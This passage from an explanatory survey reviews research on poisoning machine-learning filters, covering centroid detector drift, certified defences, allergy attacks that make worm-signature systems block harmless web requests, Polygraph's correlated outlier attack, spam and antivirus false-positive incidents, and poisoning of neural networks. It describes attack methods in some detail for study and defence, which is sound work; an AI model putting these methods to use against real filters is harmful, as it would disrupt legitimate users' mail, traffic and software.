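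A high breakdown point doesn't prevent all damage. If the adversary replaces the three smallest numbers with 7,000, the median rises from 5 to 7. It can't go higher without a fourth false number, because 7 is the largest genuine value. ANTIDOTE uses medians because of this limit, but chaff could still shift its medians somewhat.

SpamBayes has a related weakness in how it scores rare words. Dictionary emails may be only 1% of the inbox, but they can easily outnumber the ham messages that contain a particular rare word.

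Many common classifiers are also fragile. Linear classifiers, such as the support vector machine that Koh and colleagues attacked, usually learn by minimising a convex (bowl-shaped) penalty. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014) reports Long and Servedio's proof that such a learner cannot tolerate a malicious share greater than about e × γ, where γ is the margin, the gap between the boundary and the nearest clean examples. If e is 10% and γ is 0.1, the tolerable share is around 1%, up to a constant factor, whereas the general limit is 9%. Long and Servedio also found a learner that tolerates more poison by not minimising a convex penalty.

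A learner that sees only one class can tolerate less poisoning. Kearns and Li studied rules that require several conditions to hold at once, each based on one of n yes-or-no features. A learner that sees only positive examples can reach an error rate of e only if the poisoned share is below e/(n − 1). For 100 features and an error of 10%, that is about 0.1%. Network anomaly detectors also learn from only one class, but the theorem doesn't cover the PCA detector targeted by the chaff attack.

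### How far an attacker can drag a detector

A detector can limit the mean's weakness by not learning from extreme values. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how much this protects a simple detector. The detector raises an alarm when a new point lies more than a distance r from the centre, which is the average of its training data. It learns from the points it accepts, so the centre moves over time.

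The attacker wants the detector to accept a point that is currently outside the radius. The best strategy is to keep sending points at the very edge of the accepted region, in the direction of that goal. Each point passes as normal and pulls the centre slightly closer. Let n be the number of training points at the start, i the number of attack points and D the distance the centre has moved, measured in radii. If the detector never discards old data, then

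D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

A detector that keeps only n points' worth of data adapts better to changes in traffic, but the attacker can move it much faster:

D = i/n

For a detector that starts with 1,000 training points, the attacker needs approximately these numbers of points:

| Distance to move the centre | Detector keeps all data | Detector keeps a fixed amount |
|---|---|---|
| Half a radius | 650 | 500 |
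| 1 radius | 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 3 radii | 19,100 | 3,000 |
| 5 radii | 147,400 | 5,000 |

The fixed-amount formula applies when each new point replaces the current average, and it holds on average when each new point replaces a random old one. In Kloft and Laskov's simulations, the attacker also made steady progress against a detector that preserves variety by discarding the old point nearest to the new one. Progress was faster when the data had more dimensions.

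These formulas assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. If the attacker supplies only a share v, ordinary traffic keeps pulling the centre back. Each attack point pulls the centre towards a spot one radius ahead of it, while ordinary points pull it back towards its starting place, a distance of D. The forces balance on average when v = (1 − v)D, so the expected distance approaches

D = v / (1 − v)

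This is the same expression as in the Kearns and Li limit, but here it measures distance, not error. With 1% of the traffic, the attacker can move the centre by about 0.01 radii, however long the attack lasts. Moving it by half a radius takes a third of the traffic, and a full radius takes half the traffic.

Such a small shift also limits false alarms. If all ordinary traffic starts inside the radius, moving the centre by 0.01 radii can push out only points that were already within that distance of the edge. The number of false alarms depends on how much traffic lies there.

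Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and all the training data but can only add points. They also assume that ordinary traffic stays centred on the same place, so their result doesn't cover traffic whose normal pattern is changing. In their simplest version, the detector learns from every ordinary point, even those that now fall outside its radius. They call this assumption artificial and drop it in a later analysis, where the owner can stop the detector from learning if false alarms become too frequent. Without such a check, a detector that rejected ordinary points would learn from fewer of the points that keep its centre in place.

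### Certified defences

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated an upper limit on the damage from any attack, known or unknown, against a given defence and dataset. The defender first discards examples outside a permitted region, then trains a classifier on the rest. For any model θ, the worst-case loss is at most approximately

L_clean(θ) + ε × max ℓ(θ; x, y)

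L_clean is the model's average penalty on the clean data, and ε is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. The last part is the largest penalty that any single permitted example could cause. The formula holds because training minimises the total penalty on clean and poisoned data together, so the trained model's total can't be higher than θ's. An attacker can raise θ's total the most by putting all the poison at the permitted point where θ's penalty is largest.

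The researchers looked for the θ that gives the lowest limit. Their program repeatedly finds the worst permitted example for the current model, then adjusts the model to fit it better. Together, these examples form a real attack, so the program produces both an upper limit on the damage and evidence of how much is possible. Their penalty is at least 1 for every wrong answer, so a limit on the average penalty is also a limit on the error rate.

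The certificate assumes that penalties on the training data are close to those on new data, and that discarding outliers removes little useful clean data. The calculation also needs the clean data, which the owner of an already poisoned filter doesn't have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend using it to compare defences at the design stage.

They first tested a defence that knew the true centre of each class and discarded examples too far from it. The results varied greatly between datasets:

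- On images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7, and on photographs of dogs and fish, no attack they tried raised the error above 4%, even with 30 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. The certified limits were 7% for the digits and 10% for the photographs.
- On film reviews, just 3 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones raised the error from 12% to 23%.
- On emails from the Enron collection, the attack also did considerable damage, but there was a large gap between the attack and the upper limit, so the true worst case is uncertain.

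Many words in a text are irrelevant to the task, so an attacker has more ways to write an example that passes the defence but still distorts the classifier.

A real defender has to estimate the class centres from data that may be poisoned. Steinhardt and colleagues found that this version of the defence still protected both image datasets against up to 5 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones. With 30 per 100, the attacker could move the estimated centres and get more harmful examples past the defence, which raised the error to 40% on the digits and 22% on the photographs. Because the centres are means, the defence is itself sensitive to the poisoned data it was supposed to remove. Koh and colleagues point to later methods that can estimate a mean from partly poisoned data under mild assumptions.

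### Why some datasets resist poisoning

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, tried to explain these differences. They ran four leading attacks on undefended linear classifiers, adding 3 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. For each dataset, they also measured the distance between the two classes in the direction the classifier uses to separate them, and compared it with the spread within each class and with the range in which the attacker could place poison.

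The table gives their results for a linear support vector machine:

| Dataset | Error before | Increase, in percentage points | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ attacker's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogs and fish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
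| Enron email | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

For this amount of poison, the Kearns and Li formula gives a worst-case minimum error of exactly 3%. The increase in error was close to this on the three most resistant datasets and more than ten times as large on Enron. Logistic regression, another standard linear method, did no better on Enron, where its error rose by 33.1 points.

Suya and colleagues worked out the best attack exactly for a simple case in which each class follows a bell curve along a single line. The attacker places mislabeled examples at the two ends of the permitted range. This moves the boundary between the classes or, if the poison is strong enough, reverses the classifier so that it labels each class as the other. When the classes are narrow and far apart, the boundary can move some distance without misclassifying many examples, and the classifier is harder to reverse.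 A smaller permitted range also weakens each poisoned example.

A filter with a low error before the attack can still be vulnerable. The researchers removed the 3% of Enron emails closest to the decision boundary, which cut the error before the attack to 0.2%, but poisoning still raised it by 33.1 points. The Adult data had by far the highest error before the attack, yet poisoning raised it only slightly.

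The evidence outside the simple case is a correlation across a handful of datasets, several of them closely related. The resistant datasets may also have weaknesses that the four attacks missed. Still, the pattern fits the theory. In an experiment on the digits 1 and 7, gradually changing one of the factors also changed the damage gradually.

Discarding outliers on Enron limited the poisoned points an attacker could use, but it left the two classes just as close together. Poisoning raised the error to 28.8% with this defence and 34.8% without it. About 30% of the Enron training emails were spam. If the test emails had the same mix, using no filter would give an error of 30%, because all the spam would reach the inbox. The undefended filter would then be worse than no filter, and its errors would have to include some legitimate emails marked as spam.

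## Which other filters have been made to block harmless input, and has it happened in real use?

In 2006, two years before the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, researchers showed how to turn a program that writes rules to block computer worms against the network it protects. There is less evidence of such attacks in real use. Attackers have tried to corrupt the data that working filters rely on, but the best-known attempts on a spam filter were meant to let spam through. The strongest signs of deliberate false positives come from antivirus software, but nobody has publicly proved who was responsible.

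### How Autograph writes its own rules

A worm is a program that copies itself between computers over a network. A network can stop a worm by blocking traffic that contains its signature, a string of bytes found in every copy. In the early 2000s, people wrote signatures by hand, which took hours or longer. By then, a fast worm could have infected a large share of the vulnerable machines.

Kim and Karp (2004) described Autograph, a system that finds worm signatures automatically. It first picks out suspicious senders. Many worms of that period looked for victims by trying random addresses, and often no computer answered, so Autograph labels an outside machine a scanner once its connection attempts have failed at more than a few internal addresses. From then on, it stores whatever that machine sends over successful connections.

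Autograph then looks for what the stored connections have in common:

1. Cut the content of each connection into blocks, typically some tens of bytes long.
2. Count how many connections contain each block, and ignore blocks that come from only one address.
3. Turn the most common block into a signature, and set aside the connections that contain it.
4. Repeat until the signatures cover a chosen share of the stored connections, such as 95%.

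The method relies on worm traffic being plentiful and repetitive, and none of its steps examines what a block does. In a 24-hour recording from a research institute, about 5% of the stored connections were harmless, but they had little in common with one another, so their blocks ranked low. With suitable settings, the signatures caught every known worm connection in the recording and nothing else.

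An attacker can make harmless traffic repetitive too. Kim and Karp expected this to happen once attackers knew such systems were in use. They suggested that many networks could check one another's candidate signatures for false positives.

### The allergy attack

In *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, Chung and Mok (2006) carried out the attack that Kim and Karp had worried about. "Allergy" presumably refers to an immune system reacting to something harmless.

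Suppose the attacker wants a company's network to block requests for the company's own home page. The attacker's machines send malformed connection requests, which the network rejects, so Autograph labels the machines scanners. Then they connect normally and send many copies of an ordinary request for the home page. Autograph finds the same bytes in many suspicious connections and creates a signature for them. The network now blocks every visitor whose browser sends those bytes.

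Dictionary emails are correctly labeled "spam", but Autograph mislabels the requests in an allergy attack because it classifies them by the sender's earlier behavior, which the attacker controls.

Autograph has one safeguard, a blacklist of strings. It discards any candidate signature that lies entirely inside one of them. Chung and Mok gave the defender a generous blacklist, containing every block that Autograph would cut from the target requests and from five related ones, and still got around it by sending fragments.

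For example, suppose the blacklist contains two neighbouring blocks, "GET /products/catalogue/" and "index.html HTTP/1.1 Host". The attacker sends a fragment that begins near the end of the first block, "logue/index.html HTTP/1.1 Host". The piece before the usual cut, "logue/", is too short to be a block, so Autograph continues past the cut. The resulting block contains text from both blacklisted blocks but lies inside neither, so Autograph accepts it.

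The researchers didn't know where Autograph would make its cuts, so they chose fragments at random. Two attacking machines each sent 30 fragments 50 times, for a total of 3,000 connections and 100 copies of each fragment. They repeated this for three university web pages and a range of Autograph settings. When the fragments were no shorter than the shortest permitted block, at least 80% of rounds produced a harmful signature, and one signature is enough to block the page. Many of these signatures matched every request that Internet Explorer sent, so they would have blocked everyone using that browser.

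This was a laboratory test in which Autograph received only recorded attack traffic. On a live network, real worms and scans would also add traffic to the suspicious pool. Chung and Mok expected 20 machines, each sending every fragment 200 times, to outweigh that traffic, but did not test this.

### Blocking traffic that doesn't exist yet

Chung and Mok pointed out that an attacker can target future traffic to get past a defence that rejects any new signature matching a recording of normal traffic. News sites put the date in their web addresses, and Microsoft numbers its security bulletins in a predictable way. A signature containing a date next month matches nothing in the recording, but blocks real requests when that date arrives. The RONI defence has the same weakness against focused attacks on email.

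In a 2007 follow-up, Chung and Mok argued that checking against a recording cannot solve the problem as long as normal traffic has certain common characteristics. They presented two more attacks that get past this check.

Kim and Karp suggested sharing candidate signatures between networks, but this fails if the attacker targets all the networks at once. A person could inspect every signature, but that would bring back the delay that automatic systems were built to remove.

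The 2006 paper also analysed eight other signature generators without running them. Three of them show how little the attack depends on Autograph's particular design:

| System | What its signatures contain | How an attacker could make it block a harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Honeycomb | The longest string shared by connections to a decoy computer | Send the request to random addresses until the decoy has received several copies |
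| EarlyBird | 40-byte strings that travel between many different addresses | Send the request from about 30 addresses, possibly forged, to about 30 others |
| TaintCheck | Three bytes of the memory address that an attack uses to take over a program | Alter a real attack so that it uses three bytes found in the request |

Detecting attacks more accurately does not necessarily help. FLIPS, another of the eight, detects without false alarms when an attack takes over a web server. It then searches its store of odd-looking requests for the one most similar to the attack code, uses that request as the signature, and blocks anything sufficiently similar to it from then on.

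Chung and Mok's attacker sends two messages at once. One is a harmless 475-byte request with 100 bytes of gibberish on the end, which makes it odd enough for FLIPS to store. The other is a real attack, with a copy of the first message where the attack code should be. FLIPS correctly detects the real attack, searches for a match and finds the harmless request. It measures similarity as

2C / (S₁ + S₂)

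where C is the length of the longest string that two messages share, and S₁ and S₂ are their total lengths. An ordinary visitor's request shares 475 bytes with the 575-byte signature, which gives 950 / 1,050, or 0.90. That is well above the threshold for blocking.

Chung and Mok thought only one system, Vigilante, would resist. It records how an attack takes over a program, then works out which properties an input must have to do the same. A harmless request lacks those properties, so it doesn't match. But somebody has to run the vulnerable software and let attackers reach it.

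### Making normal requests look worse than the worm

Some worms change most of their content with every copy, which leaves no long string for Autograph to find. In *Polygraph* (2005), Newsome, Karp and Song dealt with this by building signatures from several short strings. In *Paragraph* (2006), the same researchers attacked their own system.

One version of Polygraph scores traffic in much the same spirit as a spam filter. For each string i that it has learned to look for, it compares how often the string appears in worm samples and in normal traffic, then multiplies the ratios of all the strings present:

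score = Π P(i | worm) / P(i | normal)

Polygraph blocks anything that scores above a threshold. It sets the threshold so that it would block no more than a chosen share of recorded normal traffic.

Newsome and colleagues describe a correlated outlier attack on Polygraph. The attacker picks a type of normal request that contains several unusual strings, then puts a random few of them in each copy of the worm, along with the strings the worm needs to work. Polygraph learns to treat all these strings as signs of the worm. A normal request of the chosen type contains all of the unusual strings, so it can score higher than the worm itself.

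For example, suppose a worm's author picks ten strings that appear together in 5% of normal requests, and puts three of them in each copy of the worm. Each string then appears in 30% of worm samples and 5% of normal requests, a ratio of 6. Suppose also that the worm's essential strings, taken together, have a ratio of 10,000.

| | Copy of the worm | Normal request of the chosen type |
|---|---|---|
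| Planted strings present | 3 | 10 |
| Score from planted strings | 6³ = 216 | 6¹⁰ ≈ 60 million |
| Score from the worm's essential strings | 10,000 | 1 (none present) |
| Total score | About 2.2 million | About 60 million |

The normal request scores so high because Polygraph multiplies the ten ratios as if each string were independent evidence. The strings always appear together, so all ten provide hardly more evidence than one would.

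No threshold can now catch the worm without also blocking 5% of normal traffic. More samples don't help, because every copy of the worm carries the same kind of misleading strings. If the owner's limit on false positives is below 5%, Polygraph sets its threshold above 60 million and misses every copy of the worm. An attacker who wants false positives instead can choose a type of request rare enough that blocking it stays within the limit, and Polygraph will block it.

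Newsome and colleagues based their case for this attack on calculations covering a wide range of values, not on a test on a live network. They also thought it would work against spam filters. A spammer could write spam using the vocabulary of job offers, so that a filter trained on it would block real offers. A careful user might hesitate to mark such a message as spam. But they doubted that tailoring spam to one person would be worthwhile.

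### Did spammers poison filters?

While researchers were attacking worm filters, the makers of spam filters disagreed about whether spam filters could be poisoned. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), Graham-Cumming noted that opinions tended to follow commercial interests. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold filters that did not learn word probabilities, warned that poisoning worked, while Process Software, which sold one that did, said poisoning had little if any effect. Graham-Cumming had an interest too, as he came from POPFile, a free learning filter.

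He separated attempts to get spam delivered from attempts to cause false positives. Most of the published work concerned delivery. He cited only one study of false positives, a 2004 technical report by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. In two tests, the share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% and from 94% to 84%.

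In the worse test, a third of the messages in the spam folder were legitimate after the attack. That is a higher proportion than in the spam folder of Priya, the hypothetical user whose poisoned filter blocked 16 real messages a day. But about one in six was legitimate before the attack, so few people would have trusted the filter even then.

Graham-Cumming then tried his own attack, flooding a filter with one-word spam to dilute its word probabilities. The attack needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 spam messages delivered, and the filter became slightly better at recognising legitimate email. He concluded that poisoning was real but "either impractical or defeatable", and that it still deserved more research.

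A few months later he helped to find an attack on POPFile itself that took much less effort. The attack, described in Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006), *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, exploited the way POPFile counted every repetition of a word. A spammer could repeat 1,000 times a common word that POPFile treated as slight evidence of ham, such as "one". The repeated word then outweighed everything else in the message, and POPFile delivered the spam.

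The two researchers later caused false positives by sending three spam messages padded with "thanks", "next" and "end", each repeated 1,000 times. POPFile classified all three as ham, and the user corrected it, as its developers encouraged people to do. After the correction, POPFile rated a short, friendly email containing those words as almost certainly spam, when it had previously rated it as almost certainly ham.

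Training a filter only on its mistakes should limit a dictionary attack, but it doesn't protect against this one. Guillion and Graham-Cumming designed their emails to be misclassified, and correcting those mistakes does the damage. However, they chose the words for one particular email, and POPFile could easily fix the problem by capping how many times it counts a word in a message. SpamBayes already counted each word only once.

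### What developers saw

In April 2008, Mason forwarded the abstract of the dictionary attack paper to the SpamBayes mailing list and added two objections (Mason 2008, *interesting paper*). Mason worked on SpamAssassin, another widely used filter, and co-wrote the 2004 report on common words with two others.

His first objection was that the new attack closely resembled the one in that report, and that he had not seen spammers use it in the four years since. He was in a good position to notice, so this is useful evidence, but it is one person's impression. Poisoning may also be hard to recognise, because a message full of odd words could be ordinary spam whose sender hopes to get it past the filter.

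Nelson's 2010 thesis reproduces several real emails that look suspiciously like dictionary or focused attacks, with many rare words and no advertisement. Training a filter on them would probably have made it treat those words as signs of spam. But it's impossible to tell from the emails alone whether they were attacks, because an advertisement that lost its sales pitch through a programming error might look much the same.

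Mason also wondered how large the attack messages had to be, and suggested limiting the number of words a filter learns from each message. The attack does rely on enormous emails. He thought RONI might be worth adding to SpamBayes anyway.

Spammers also had little reason to cause false positives. They earn money when people read their advertisements, and getting the next message delivered pays sooner than ruining a filter and waiting for its owner to switch it off.

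The attempts to poison Gmail fit this explanation. Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that advanced groups of spammers regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. These attempts targeted a filter in everyday use, but the spammers wanted it to let spam through rather than block harmless mail.

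The reporting button gave them control over labels, which the dictionary attacker lacks. In principle, someone with enough accounts could use it the other way and report a competitor's newsletters as spam, but Bursztein's account does not describe such an attack.

### Harmless files and antivirus software

Antivirus companies have a stronger motive to cause false positives in rivals' products, because customers abandon a product that deletes their working files. VirusTotal, a scanning service, collects data on suspicious files and shares it with antivirus companies, so one company's verdict can influence another's product.

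In 2010 Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow antivirus company, publicised an experiment showing that antivirus companies could be led to flag harmless files. According to Krebs on Security (2015), a German computer magazine created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that Kaspersky detected them as malicious. Within a week and a half, other companies had declared all ten dangerous. A false report from a trusted source was enough to cause this, without anyone studying the other products or crafting a special file.

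Five years later, Reuters reported that two anonymous former employees had accused Kaspersky of secretly doing something similar. According to iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, they said the company had tried for more than a decade to trick rival products into treating harmless files as malicious. They named Microsoft, AVG and Avast among the targets, and said some rival products had deleted or disabled important files on customers' computers. They also said the company's co-founder, Eugene Kaspersky, had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller companies he thought were copying his software.

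The alleged method resembles the allergy attack. *Report claims Kaspersky faked malware to trip up competitors' products* (2015) says that, according to the former employees, Kaspersky staff studied how rival products identified malware, then built malicious-looking files that matched the signatures of common, harmless ones. A rival product that learned to block the fake file would also block the genuine one. The Reuters story gave few details about, for example, which files the alleged campaign had used.

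Eugene Kaspersky denied the accusations. In a statement quoted in BGR's *World's Top Antivirus Firm Accused Of Sabotaging Microsoft And Other Rivals*, he said that his company "never conducted any secret campaign to trick competitors" into false positives. DV Hardware reports that the company also claimed to be a victim, saying that an unknown outsider manipulated it in November 2012 into flagging files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the games service Steam.

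The evidence that someone was doing this is stronger than the evidence that it was Kaspersky. According to the version of the story in the Lincoln Daily News, executives at three of the alleged victims, Microsoft, AVG and Avast, had told Reuters before the allegation appeared that unknown parties had tried to induce false positives in recent years. They did not comment when Reuters asked whether Kaspersky was responsible. The case against Kaspersky rests on two anonymous sources.

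It is also unclear how much machine learning contributed to these incidents. A company that copied a rival's verdicts into its own list would have blocked the ten harmless files without training anything. The incidents show that attackers may want false positives and can use shared data to cause them, but they are much weaker evidence about how well a learned filter resists carefully designed poisoned data.

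According to DV Hardware, security executives said in 2015 that false positives had become less of a problem, partly because companies had grown more reluctant to accept a competitor's verdict. Being more careful about whose labels to trust is a simpler defence than RONI or ANTIDOTE.

### What industry worries about

Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed 28 organisations and asked which attack would affect them most. More chose poisoning than any other attack, yet most lacked the tools to protect their systems. The answers show concern about poisoning, not how often it happens, and they don't separate attacks that block harmless input from attacks that let harmful input through.

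MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has an entry on spamming a system with "chaff data". "Chaff" means something different here than in the research on network monitors. In the ATLAS entry, an attacker sends a finished system inputs that set off many detections, so that analysts waste time reviewing them. This attack can make a filter too tiresome to use without poisoning it.

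## Do these attacks work on neural networks?

SpamBayes and the traffic detector learn by fairly simple arithmetic, so an attacker can work out by hand what to send them. A neural network passes its input through layers of adjustable numbers called weights, and a large network has millions of them. Nobody can tell by inspection how one extra training example will change them all, so researchers use a computer to search for poisoned examples.

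In the best-known tests, adding three poisoned images for every 100 clean ones lowered the accuracy of networks trained from scratch by between 1 and 14 percentage points. Altering every training image slightly can make a network worse than random guessing, but an outsider attacking a filter can rarely alter all of its training data.

### Searching for the worst training example

The search methods began with a simpler kind of model. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary, and only the training examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it affect where it lies. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, looked for the single extra example that would do the most harm:

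1. Copy an example from one class and give it the other class's label.
2. Train the model with this example included, and measure its errors on a separate validation set.
3. Calculate which small change to the example would raise those errors fastest.
4. Make the change, retrain, and repeat until the errors stop rising.

The measure of error was the hinge loss:

Σ max(0, 1 − y·f(x))

Here y is the true label, +1 or −1, and f(x) is the model's score for a validation example x. The penalty is zero when the model is right by a large enough margin and grows as the score moves towards the wrong side.

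The third step is possible because small changes to the attack example shift the boundary smoothly, as long as the same training examples still determine the boundary. The researchers could therefore write an exact formula for the effect of each change.

Experiments tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images at a time. In the runs reported in detail, one crafted image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The search gradually made a 7 labelled "1" look more like a 1. Adding more such images did more damage on average, but the results varied a lot between runs, as expected with so few training images.

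Biggio and colleagues pointed out that their attacker chooses the labels, which a spammer usually cannot do. They also assumed that the attacker has the victim's training data, though similar data might work instead.

### Why large networks are harder to poison

The same search can be written for any model:

max over P of L(V, w*), where w* = argmin over w of L(T ∪ P, w)

T is the clean training data, P the poison, V the validation set, L the total penalty for errors, and w the model's weights. In the inner problem, the victim trains on T and P together to get the weights w*. In the outer problem, the attacker looks for a P that makes w* do badly on V. Every change to P changes w*, so in principle the attacker has to retrain the victim's model after each step.

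To avoid this, the attacker needs to know how w* responds to a small change in P. A formula gives this for a support vector machine. For a neural network, the usual formula involves a table of second derivatives with a row and a column for every weight. ResNet-18, a common image network, has about 11 million weights, so its table would have more than 100 trillion entries. The formula is also less reliable for networks, because it describes small movements around a single best solution, and training a network can lead to many different ones.

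*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) presents an attack that uses second derivatives without computing the full table of them. The attack alternates between improving the poison and training the victim's model for a few steps. A second neural network produces the poison and can generate thousands of images at once. The attack changes the images but leaves their labels correct.

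They compared it with older attacks on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. Each attack added three poisoned images for every 100 clean ones:

| Attack | Accuracy lost by a linear model | Accuracy lost by a convolutional network | Hours to attack the convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing labels | 1.52 points | 0.01 | 0 |
| Min-max (Steinhardt and colleagues) | 2.55 | −0.42 | 63 |
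| Improved min-max (Koh and colleagues) | 2.79 | 0.06 | 246 |
| Back-gradient (2017) | 2.53 | 0.09 | 2,153 |
| The 2022 attack | 2.79 | 1.11 | 75 |

The older attacks damaged the linear model almost as much as the new one did, but they did practically no damage to the convolutional network, a type of network built for images. One of them made the network slightly more accurate. The back-gradient attack follows only part of the victim's training to save time, but it still took about 90 days.

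Some of the older attacks failed because they relied on the penalty being convex, which it isn't for a neural network. The min-max attack has another weakness, which is that it maximises the penalty on the clean and poisoned data together. That total can be high just because the poison is hard to fit, even if the model still classifies clean images correctly.

Small experiments had also made poisoning look easier than it is. The back-gradient attack had worked on a network trained on 1,000 digits, but when Lu and colleagues enlarged the training set and kept the poison at 3%, both this attack and the one on support vector machines became weaker. Mislabelled examples did very little harm to networks. The convolutional network lost only 0.07 points even when the researchers added one mislabelled example for every clean image.

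The 2022 attack did more damage on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. It took 162 hours of computation spread over eight graphics processors and reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.95% to 89.41%. The network made about twice as many mistakes but still classified about nine in ten images correctly.

### Aiming for a particular bad model

A year later, the same three researchers more than doubled the damage in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023). They first produced a bad model by changing the weights directly, then searched for poison that would lead training towards it. This refines the method Koh and colleagues used on spam data, which chose poison whose loss gradients cancel those of the clean data at the bad model.

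| Poisoned images per 100 clean ones | Accuracy lost by ResNet-18, 2022 attack | Accuracy lost by ResNet-18, 2023 attack |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.5 points | 13.7 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 16.4 |
| 100 | 17.2 | 18.3 |

With three poisoned images per 100, the newer attack reduces ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 81%, the same as that of Priya's poisoned spam filter. But none of CIFAR-10's ten classes is "harmless", so we can't tell from this figure how the attack would affect a filter's false positives.

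Going from 3 to 100 poisoned images lowers performance by less than five additional points. The bad model the attack was aiming for would have lowered performance by only 21.7 points, and a small amount of poison causes most of that drop.

Reaching the bad model exactly takes much more. For a linear model with two classes and a standard penalty, the logistic loss, Lu and colleagues proved that the attacker needs at least this many poisoned examples per clean one:

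τ = max(p / 0.28, 0)

The quantity p measures how strongly the clean examples push training away from the chosen bad model, along the direction of that model's weights. Each poisoned example can offset at most about 0.28 of this push, however extreme it is. If p is 0.14, the attacker needs at least one poisoned example for every two clean ones. Linear regression, which predicts numbers, has no such threshold because a single example can offset any push if it is extreme enough.

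For ResNet-18, the researchers estimated the threshold at 129 poisoned images per 100 clean ones. The limit they proved for ten classes is about a quarter of that. Both figures apply to one particular bad model and do not cap the damage from other bad models.

The most harmful poison is also the easiest to spot. Some poisoned images of handwritten digits had pixel values that no real image could have. Restricting these values to the normal range cut the convolutional network's loss from 9.6 points to 5.9. Sever, a defence that discards examples with an unusual influence on the weights, reduced it further to 4.4.

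The gap is wider for a cheaper and now common way of building a classifier. Instead of training a whole network, the owner takes one that somebody else has already trained, leaves it unchanged, and trains only a small final layer on top. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, attacked that final layer with 3% poison:

| Use of the pre-trained network | Accuracy lost if poison may look like nonsense | Accuracy lost if poison must resemble real images |
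|---|---|---|
| Same images as in pre-training | 29.5 points | 2.5 |
| A new set of images | 39.4 | 4.4 |

The researchers then got somewhat better results with natural-looking poison by first working out the harmful features and then looking for images that have them. Still, removing obviously strange training examples gives an owner a lot of protection. The attackers in all three papers also know the victim's clean training data and model, which a spammer normally doesn't know.

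### Changing every training example slightly

Around 2019, other researchers began to study a much stronger attacker, who can alter the whole training set but only by amounts people would hardly notice. The altered data is called unlearnable because a model trained on it performs badly on clean data.

In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) borrowed their method from test-time attacks. These attacks use adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes calculated to make a trained model misjudge them. The researchers trained a network on clean photographs, then altered each photograph until that network misclassified it, keeping the original label. No pixel value changed by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. They then trained new networks on the altered photographs.

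A new ResNet-18 trained on altered CIFAR-10 images fitted them almost perfectly but classified only 6.25% of clean test images correctly, below the 10% expected from random guessing. Adding the same amount of random noise instead left accuracy at 90.5%, so the choice of changes mattered far more than their size. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a version of the attack that moved the images in each class towards one particular wrong class cut accuracy from 66.6% to 1.5%.

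The method also avoids the two-level problem because the network used to make the poison stays fixed, so the attacker doesn't have to predict how the victim's training will respond. The poison worked on several other kinds of network, even though the attacker knew nothing about the victim's network.

Fowl and colleagues think that networks trained on the altered images learn real features under the wrong labels. To make one network mistake a dog for a cat, the attack adds faint patterns that networks associate with cats. The image keeps the label "dog", so a new network trained on it learns that cat patterns mean "dog" and then calls real cats dogs. The poisoned networks' errors followed this pattern. When the researchers relabelled each altered image with the class the first network had mistaken it for, accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.7%.

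### Why the changes work as shortcuts

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) offer another explanation, which covers more of these attacks, in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*. They separated the changes made by four methods from the photographs and tried to sort them by class with a linear model. The model fitted the changes from three of the methods perfectly and got at least 91% right on those from the fourth, adversarial examples. The same kind of model reached only 50% on the clean photographs.

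The changes therefore make the training classes easy for a network to tell apart. If a network can label every "dog" image by a faint pattern, training does little to teach it what dogs look like. Clean test images don't have the pattern, so the network fails on them.

To check that this was enough to cause the damage, Yu and colleagues made patterns unrelated to any photograph. They drew random points in clusters, one cluster for each class, turned each point into a grid of coloured squares, and added it faintly to an image. Making these for all of CIFAR-10 took less than three seconds, compared with about an hour for the earlier methods. The patterns reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.7% to 13.5%.

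Wrong labels on real features cannot fully explain the damage, because random patterns also cause damage and contain no cat features. Mislabeled features may still explain why adversarial examples do more damage, reducing accuracy to 6.25%.

The attack depends heavily on altering everything. Fowl and colleagues mixed clean and altered CIFAR-10 images and compared the results with training on the clean ones alone:

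| Share of images left clean | Trained on the clean images only | Trained on clean and altered images |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.3% |
| 10% | 82.3% | 85.3% |
| 20% | 87.9% | 88.2% |
| 50% | 92.5% | 92.2% |
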